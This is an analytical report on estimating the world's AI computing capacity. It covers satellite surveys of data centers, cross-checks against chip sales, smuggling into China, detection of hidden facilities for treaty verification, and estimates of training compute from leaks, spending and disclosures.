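Dividing 946 MW by 1.5 kilowatts per chip gives 631,000 chips, which is 43% too many. Counting each of those chips as one H100 gives 631,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates 1.11 million. Each new chip uses about 50% more power than an H100 but does roughly 2.5 times the work, so this method overstates the number of chips and understates the computing power.

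The filing also allows a rare check on outside estimates. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, enough for roughly 200 MW of cooling or 110,000 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September and also estimated about 200 MW. Both results fit the filing's figures for the first cluster. However, Epoch AI's original entry, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, credits earlier posts by Elon Musk as well as the images, so the chip count wasn't a blind prediction.

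The evidence for the expansion is less direct. Epoch AI's calculations for June 2026 suggest that the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generating capacity for about 900 MW. Epoch's staff concluded that the company had carried out the plan in its filing, so they used the filing's total of 440,000 chips. Images can only show that the site was able to run that many by then.

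A GB200 is a module containing two B200 chips, but people in the industry usually use the name for a single chip. The filing's power figures are consistent with its 110,000 processors being single chips. If they were modules, 210 MW would provide 0.95 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server, less than the 1.2 kilowatts that the older H100 needs.

Most owners don't disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI guesses the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened in spring 2025 uses B200s. A wrong guess can greatly distort the estimate of computing power even if the estimate of electrical power is right. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its chip mix for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China, adding several other types to the single one it had assumed. The estimated electrical power fell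 only from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing power fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents.

### Dating each stage

Large data centers open building by building, so a historical record needs a date for each stage. Successive images show when an owner cleared the land, put on the roofs and installed the cooling. It is harder to tell when a finished building began operating.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the clues staff used to assess a site in Inner Mongolia. They judged the first building operational by June 11, 2025, because it looked complete and the image had colored smears over some of the fans, a sign of motion. In March 2026, vapor above the cooling towers suggested that it was still running. Cars parked in front were part of the evidence for another building. A local government announced a completion filing for a third in September 2026. Epoch AI added three months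 for installing servers, which puts the opening in late December.

These dates can be wrong by months. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says it corrected its dates for Abilene in April 2026, after a post by Oracle implied that only about 200 MW was operational there. Epoch AI moved the date for the 600 MW stage from April 1 to late May, and the date for the last two buildings from July to November.

Announcements can be less reliable. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its Ajman site were complete. According to the Federation's report, an image from April 3 shows that part of the foundations was still missing, and in one from August the steelwork was perhaps only nearing completion. Khazna might have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later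 gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW). 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found only 350 MW of cooling in a satellite image. Epoch AI's current entry for the site lists 239 MW of IT power for that month. A record based on announcements would have overstated the site's power by a factor of about four.

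### The largest sites in late 2026

By November 30, 2026, Epoch AI had covered 99 sites with a combined 15,700 MW of IT power. The table shows the five largest. The ranges apply Epoch AI's general factor of 1.4 to each estimate.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power, MW | 80% range, MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 890–1,744 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 741–1,452 | 818,000 |
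| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 589–1,154 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 483–946 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 454–890 | 769,000 |

The ranking of data centers by power can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, puts New Carlisle first. New Carlisle still led on November 27, when Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, but within three days the Colossus 2 entry had grown by 300 MW. Nobody installs that much equipment so quickly, so the date of the change is better evidence of when Epoch AI updated the entry than of when the hardware started running.

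The estimates are also too uncertain to rank the data centers with confidence. If their errors are independent and typical of the database, the chance that Colossus 2 has more IT power than New Carlisle is only about 70%. The SpaceX filing supports most of the figure for Colossus 2, so the actual chance may be somewhat higher.

Colossus 2 has a clearer lead in computing power, with 45% more than Abilene. New Carlisle drops to third on that measure because it gets about 790 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. Improvements in chips have also made the record for computing power grow faster than the record for electrical power. Epoch AI found that since mid-2024 the computing record had doubled every seven months and the electrical record every ten.

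The ranking will probably change again. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, when New Carlisle should have 1,925 MW.

The database mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, so it adds little to the record of earlier years. Old satellite images are easier to get than new ones, and researchers could use the same methods to look for large clusters from those years.

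### Capacity, chips and tenants

A building with enough power for 100,000 chips may contain fewer. To account for this, Epoch AI multiplies the reported capacity of Huawei's buildings at Horinger by 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the surrounding district. The share in Huawei's buildings could be quite different.

Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, when an image showed that xAI had removed some chillers and hadn't yet connected a new substation. It restored the higher figure in November. The chips probably stayed in the building throughout, and the lower figure reflects how many the site could power and cool. Actual power consumption is lower still, since data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity.

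A data center next to AI buildings may not do AI work. Epoch AI had counted five older data centers and a tent-like building as part of Prometheus's AI capacity. In April 2026 an industry expert who knew the project said that the tent wasn't for AI and that the five older data centers weren't the ones Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s. Epoch AI removed all six buildings, which cut the site's projected size from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

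Images are even less help in finding out who uses the chips. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1. As of mid-June, Epoch AI had seen no major changes at the site since February apart from some solar panels, so images could not have revealed the new tenant. The rental announcement did roughly confirm Epoch AI's estimates of 340 MW and 230,000 GPUs, giving figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Colossus 2 has three users: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, so its full capacity is an upper limit on what any of them can use there for training.

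Epoch AI guesses at the tenants of some data centers. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a 221 MW site in China whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In October 2026, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner and user of a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. On the same day, it replaced part of the site's assumed future hardware with an older chip, and the projected computing power fell from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

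A ranking by site also can't show how much hardware a training run used if the run spanned several campuses, as some of Google's have. Finding out which buildings work together usually requires information from the company.

### Hiding a large data center

Many sites are missing from the database because nobody has examined them yet. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's estimate of 15% coverage in November 2025. Coverage roughly tripled over the next year, and much of the increase probably came from more thorough searching. Deliberate concealment is a different problem, and most of the research on it concerns international agreements to limit AI, which would need a way to find undeclared hardware.

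Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that this kind of detection becomes unreliable as sites get smaller. Drawing on earlier work, they say satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Small sites look more like ordinary buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips also have unknown owners, which is enough chips to fill some hidden sites.

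The 10 MW limit is low enough for a record of the largest installations. Matching the power of Colossus 2 would take more than a hundred sites of that size, and they would have to be linked to work on one task. In practice, however, an analyst would probably miss some sites above the limit. Epoch AI considers sites below 100 MW hard to find, and it is easier to detect a large building than to recognize its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and may not always distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

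Infrared images may help with the second problem. Chips run and need cooling around the clock, so a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take infrared images at resolutions as fine as 3.5 meters per pixel. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with suppliers' records, news reports and social media, and then inspecting suspicious sites. Independent researchers can use most of these sources but have no authority to inspect sites.

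An underground or underwater site would avoid some of the usual signs of a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that supplying power and cooling would be feasible, but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. Large training runs break down often, as Meta's did with Llama 3.1 405B, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed underwater capsule.

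Existing underwater projects are far smaller than the hypothetical cluster, which would need 150 to 200 MW. A partly submerged data center near Shanghai was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues think AI hardware is less likely to be hidden underwater than underground or in sites disguised as other industry, though they don't rule it out. They expect satellite images to be most useful during construction and maintenance. Once an underwater site is running, its heat would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water.

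## Checking the count against chip sales

Anyone who hides a data center still has to buy chips for it, and only a few companies sell AI chips in large numbers. Analysts can use those companies' accounts to estimate how many chips exist, convert the total to a common unit, and subtract the chips at known sites. The remainder roughly measures what the site surveys have missed.

*Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains estimates worked out by hand. Earlier reports had put a year's production at 1.5 to 2 million H100s, but that didn't match NVIDIA's revenue, so the post uses a higher figure. Epoch AI now regularly makes such estimates for six chip designers.

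### An example from NVIDIA's accounts

NVIDIA, the largest seller, seldom says how many chips it has shipped, but it publishes its revenue every quarter. NVIDIA (2026) reported $89.0 billion from data centers for the three months to July 26, 2026. Part of this paid for networking, the switches and cables that connect the chips. According to Epoch AI, computing products have made up 80% to 85% of data-center revenue in recent years. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of this computing revenue, and software and cloud services for the rest.

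The next step is to divide by the revenue per chip. By late 2025 most of NVIDIA's sales were of the B300. Epoch AI prices the B300 at $38,000 to $49,000 and the slightly older B200 at $33,000 to $42,000. Prices may have risen since then, because memory has become a larger part of the cost of making a chip. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for complete B300 racks, although that included networking. A range of $33,000 to $55,000 covers all these figures. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, each chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

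| | Fewest chips | Middle | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing products, share of $89.0 billion | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Hardware, share of computing products | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Hardware revenue | $67.6 billion | $71.2 billion | $74.9 billion |
| Revenue per chip | $55,000 | $43,000 | $33,000 |
| Chips | 1.2 million | 1.7 million | 2.3 million |
| H100-equivalents | 3.1 million | 4.1 million | 5.7 million |

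The highest estimate is almost twice the lowest, mainly because they use different chip prices. Without the deductions, dividing the full $89.0 billion by $43,000 would give 25% more chips than the middle estimate. In NVIDIA's annual figures, as Epoch AI lists them, computing products account for 75% to 89% of the total. Using that range would widen the estimate only slightly, to between 1.15 and 2.4 million chips.

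All three counts may be somewhat high, because the calculation treats any revenue from NVIDIA's non-GPU data-center processors as revenue from B200s and B300s. NVIDIA announced in the same report that one of these processors, the Groq 3 LPX, was in full production.

Estimating computing power from chip sales requires new prices and speeds for each generation of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Nvidia's data-center revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the following quarter, and nearly a fifth of it came from the new Vera Rubin platform. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, applying last year's ratio of computing power to dollars would underestimate this year's total by about a third.

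### How well the estimates hold up

Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, provided a rare check in late 2025. He said that through October the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 6 million Blackwells, the generation that includes the B200 and B300. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Both figures exclude China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. The errors partly cancel, and in H100-equivalents the model's total is about 7% below Huang's. This isn't a fully independent test, because Epoch AI had adjusted some of its H100 and H200 prices in light of his statement.

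Google's TPUs require more guesswork. Google buys them from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom chips, and Google probably accounted for about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each type of TPU by adding Broadcom's profit margin to what the chip costs to make. Its middle estimates are $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the v7, so $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e chips or 1 million v7 chips. Google doesn't publish the mix of chips it buys, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it.

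The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was much further off. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total at 2.5 million chips, partly by estimating how many were at two large data centers and what share of all Trainium2s those sites held. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Estimates of Huawei's AI chips for 2025 range from 200,000, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 805,000, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses 800,000.

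Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes another check, which compares the silicon wafers, packaging and memory that a given number of chips would need with estimates of the available supply. This could expose a chip estimate that is far too high, since nobody can ship more chips than the supply of parts allows.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two from bottom to top. The database leaves out custom chips from Meta and Microsoft, as well as chips from Intel and several start-ups. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

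### How much the site surveys missed

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI has since estimated a cumulative total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025.

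Pilz and colleagues used earlier totals of this kind to judge how complete their dataset was. They estimated that it covered about 10% of the combined performance of all AI chips produced until 2025 and about 15% of the chip stocks of the largest companies as of early 2025.

The other 90% includes chips that were not in AI supercomputers. Some were in clusters too small to qualify, some did not yet have a building to go in, and some had been retired. Even a perfect search for AI supercomputers would therefore have found less than 100% of total production. The large companies probably put a larger share of their chips in big clusters, which may help explain why coverage was higher for them.

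Coverage also varied by type of chip. By March 2025, Pilz and colleagues had found roughly 830,000 H100s and H200s. That was at least a fifth of those sold outside China, since the total was only 4 million seven months later. If the dataset had a fifth of these chips but only a tenth of all AI computing power, it must have had a much smaller share of some other types. TPUs are an obvious candidate because Google publishes so little about them. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so it could easily own any record-setting system missing from the dataset.

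Epoch AI's newer data-center database covers Amazon's chips much better. Its estimates for the end of 2025 are about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at Madison, Mississippi, or 74% of the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. But the upper ends of the ranges for the two sites, 1 million and 540,000, add up to more chips than Amazon said it had. A sales total can therefore reveal an overestimate at known sites as well as a gap in the survey.

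The comparison is not an independent check for xAI, because Epoch AI estimates how many chips the company owns from the same data-center database. For other companies, Epoch AI uses chipmakers' disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. Information about who buys AMD's chips is especially limited, so Epoch AI extrapolates from 2024 estimates in which most of them went to Meta and Microsoft.

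National totals can show whether a site survey is biased toward one country. Pilz and colleagues found 75% of the performance in their dataset in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The periods differ, but the similar shares suggest that the survey didn't miss Chinese systems much more often than American ones.

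That comparison can't rule out a large amount of computing power missing from both sources. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates that both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but its authors would be shocked if their number were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude. They didn't know how much foreign computing power China uses remotely or how many chips smugglers bring in.

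### Chips smuggled into China

Smuggling hardly affects the world total, because the makers have already sold the chips, but it means many of them are counted in the wrong country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

One method starts with indictments and news reports about chips that went missing from legal supply chains. The missing chips add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in NVIDIA chips, although the indictment explicitly says that only $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case resembles the sales method on a small scale, comparing one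 company's imports with the chips found at its sites. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA GPUs, but NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are.

Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes a detection rate of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

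The other method estimates how many chips Chinese dealers sell. Following an earlier model, it assumes that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024 and that a dealer typically sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass the dealers, Epoch AI gets about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The combined estimate has a narrower range than either method gives alone. That is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, and both rely on some of the same news reports.

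Epoch AI compares its results with those of Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103 (13–599) | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312 (176–565) | 452 (194–1,300) |
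| Epoch AI | 159 (64–419) | 480 (189–1,289) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based its dealer model on CNAS's. Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it estimates that smugglers moved more chips (466,000 over the two years, versus Zakaria's 378,000) and partly because it assumes more of them were newer models.

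Records of individual purchases cover far fewer chips. CNAS (2025) cites news reports of tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in 2024, but the individual orders it describes are much smaller, such as one for 2,400 H100s. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

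Smuggled chips probably haven't been used to build an unknown cluster larger than any known one. Dealers mostly sell them in batches of a few hundred or a few thousand. Even if all the hardware in the Supermicro case had gone to one site, it would have provided about 141,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 200,000 chips Colossus was running in February 2025.

### From a world total to the largest machine

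NVIDIA sells enough chips that a large installation could exist without anyone having found it. By the middle estimate, the chips sold in its July quarter have nearly three times the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026. In the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware, $47.5 billion of NVIDIA's data-center revenue came from customers other than the largest cloud companies. At the same ratio of computing power to revenue, that would buy about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has. These chips presumably went to many buyers, but the revenue figure doesn't show how many each one received.

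Sales can still set an upper limit on the size of an installation. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, sold about 135,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each is equivalent to 0.26 H100s, so all of them together would equal about 35,000 H100s. No installation built from these chips could have held the record in those years. Such limits are most useful for new or rare chips, and for checking rumors about them.

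The total also includes chips that aren't running yet, because Epoch AI tries to count chips once they are ready to install. NVIDIA says its largest cloud customers got Vera Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. But even short delays matter, because the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that steady rate, a one-month delay would leave about 7% of all the computing power ever sold not yet running, and a three-month delay about 20%. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, though it expects their effect to be small because most of the stock is new.

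Sales figures don't show whether a chip trains models or serves them to users, since the same chip can do both. Nor do they show how a company divides its chips between research and other uses. The H100-equivalent is also a poor measure of the capacity to serve models, because that capacity depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

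Chip sales can't be used to check the count for most of the historical record. Epoch AI's sales series begins in 2022 for NVIDIA, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Earlier researchers often used hardware designed and sold for other purposes. For example, sales of the graphics cards used to train AlexNet mostly reflect demand from people who played video games.

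## What unpublished projects use

Chip sales show roughly how much hardware exists, but companies publish little about what they do with it. Some release a model without disclosing how much compute they used to train it, and some train models they never release. All of them also use compute for experiments and failed runs, and governments may have secret AI projects.

Analysts can estimate the computing power used for released models from leaks, spending, known hardware and test scores. Financial documents give a rough idea of how much a few companies spend on experiments. Unreleased models mostly come to light when a company or a journalist mentions one, and there is almost no public evidence about classified work.

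### How companies stopped publishing

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, gives the model's size as 175 billion parameters and its training compute as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The short formula gives almost the same total for 300 billion tokens. On hardware, OpenAI wrote only that it had used V100 chips on part of a Microsoft cluster. Microsoft had just announced a machine for OpenAI with 10,000 GPUs. At 30% utilization, 10,000 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in ten days, while 1,000 would have needed 97 days. The paper discloses more than most, but it doesn't show how much of the machine OpenAI used.

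Three years later, OpenAI left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. The report's charts plot performance against compute, but on a scale where GPT-4 equals 1, so readers can't work out the total compute. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researcher Rishi Bommasani said that AI companies in general were becoming less transparent.

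Meta, which had published nearly everything about Llama 3.1, released no technical report for Llama 4 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Google was so late in publishing documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers asked about its earlier promises to do so. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it had limited data on the training compute of closed models released after early 2025. As of October 2026, there seemed to be no public compute estimate for OpenAI's Astra models or for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers its performance and efficiency but gives no figure for compute.

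### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model. Nine of the questions concern compute: the total for the final training run, the total including research, the duration, the hardware, its provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its compute among teams.

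| Company | Model | Score on compute |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 100% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 44% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 22% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 22% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 11% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 11% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 11% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 11% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0% |
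| OpenAI | o3 | 0% |

A score of 11% means one point out of nine. Only nine companies scored any points, and nine disclosed who provided their computing, so the four companies at 11% must have disclosed only the provider. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training run used. Wan and colleagues point out that the companies whose models used the most compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least.

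The average score across all 100 questions was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2025 drop exaggerates the change in companies' behavior, because the team replaced 55 of the questions, made others stricter and kept only nine as they were. The compute questions changed less. In 2024, 14 companies wrote reports for the index, and several revealed their training compute or hardware there for the first time. Only seven did so in 2025, and the team had to search public documents for the other six companies it scored. Microsoft and NVIDIA were among those that declined to take part. AI21 Labs also became less open about compute, disclosing 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no compute figure in 2025.

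Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute even when its developer scores low. Alibaba got one point on compute, but it released Qwen 3's parameters and disclosed the size of its training data. The largest version has 22 billion active parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, outsiders have neither number. The companies chose these models in May 2025 or soon after, so the index doesn't cover models from 2026.

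### Estimates from leaks, hardware and spending

The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute comes from a leak. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilization. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which gives a total between 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This range looks precise only because all the inputs come from the same report, and OpenAI has never confirmed them.

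OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware used to train it than about the number of operations. It used satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, and thought training probably lasted from May to September 2024.

| GPT-4.5 | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
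| Length of run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Rental price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

The rental cost is $130 million if all the inputs take their low values and $1.2 billion if they all take their high values. At 40% utilization, the same extremes correspond to 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once, so these ranges are wider than true 80% intervals. For other OpenAI models, Epoch AI had to guess the number of operations directly. Its range is 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, but 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for the video model Sora Turbo, a factor of 100.

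Chip time can be estimated from spending, because spending divided by the price per GPU-hour gives GPU-hours. If a company spent $100 million on one run at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, it got 7.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allow for prices of $1.50 to $3 and a utilization of 15% to 35% in most training. With those ranges, the same $100 million buys 1.8 to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an uncertainty of almost a factor of five even when the spending is known exactly.

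Whole fleets are somewhat easier to estimate than single runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the chips used by five developers at the end of 2025, including those they rent and those they use to serve customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Important evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own figures for electrical power |
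| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and guesses about how it divides them |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's memo, cloud bills, known sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and outside estimates of their use |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Surveys of its data centers |

The memo about Anthropic came from OpenAI, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would explain the difference. Even so, a rival's guess is a poor basis for an estimate, so the interval for Anthropic is wide.

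OpenAI's 2024 figures let us compare an estimate based on spending with one based on power. By Epoch AI's count, the company spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year. At $2 per H100-hour, that would rent 387,000 H100s for the whole year. But OpenAI's power figures imply only 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of the year and 386,000 at the end. If OpenAI paid $3 an hour, the spending would cover 258,000 chips, close to the midpoint of that range. The two methods agree to within a factor of two, which is about as close as one could expect.

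### Estimates from test scores

Analysts can also estimate a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. They take models whose training compute they know, fit a line relating score to the logarithm of compute, and use it to find the compute that matches the new model's score. If scores rise by five points for each tenfold increase in compute, and models with equal compute typically differ from the line by up to five points, the estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low.

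The line also moves over time. Developers find better training methods, choose better data, and train new models on the output of older ones, so a recent model can reach a given score with less compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 did better on most tests. A line fitted to older models would probably have given GPT-5 the higher compute estimate. OpenAI had improved the later stages of training, which used to take a small share of the total compute.

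Test scores are probably most useful for rejecting an implausible claim about a model that resembles its contemporaries, but they give no information about the size of the machine.

### Final runs and the rest of research

OpenAI's $6.8 billion for 2024 comes from documents the company gave investors that September, which journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, the documents list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running models for users) and $1 billion for research, which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would make the full cost of 2024 research $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them, for a total of $5 billion. Assuming three years instead would raise that total to $6 billion.

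Epoch AI compared this total with the estimated cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It shifted the period a quarter later because companies train models some time before releasing them. The final runs cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. That total is approximate because the documents included forecasts for the last quarter of 2024.

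Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu did the same calculation for them.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

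MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's share may be somewhat too high, because its total leaves out the hardware it owns. Denain and Wu also give inconsistent values for utilization in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model learns from scored attempts. They put it at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix.

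These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation are probably different. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. If final runs take 10% of the spending and run at 40% utilization, and everything else runs at 20%, then final runs perform about 18% of the operations.

The evidence is still fairly convincing that most research compute goes to something other than the runs in datasets of released models, since the pattern appears in three companies that differ in size and country. At OpenAI, the other 90% could be thousands of small experiments, the production of artificial training data, or a few very large failures. The accounts look the same in each case, so they don't show that OpenAI had secret runs ten times as large as GPT-4.5.

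Final training runs can be a misleading guide to growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI, the final run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company's total cloud spending for 2025 was $16 billion, according to later reports. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and development, so actual research spending was probably near the projection.

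Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing gives a more recent total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, and free access took at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The company treats its compute as one shared resource and doesn't disclose the split between training and research, so nobody can repeat Denain and Wu's calculation from the filing alone.

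### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips and its larger fleet

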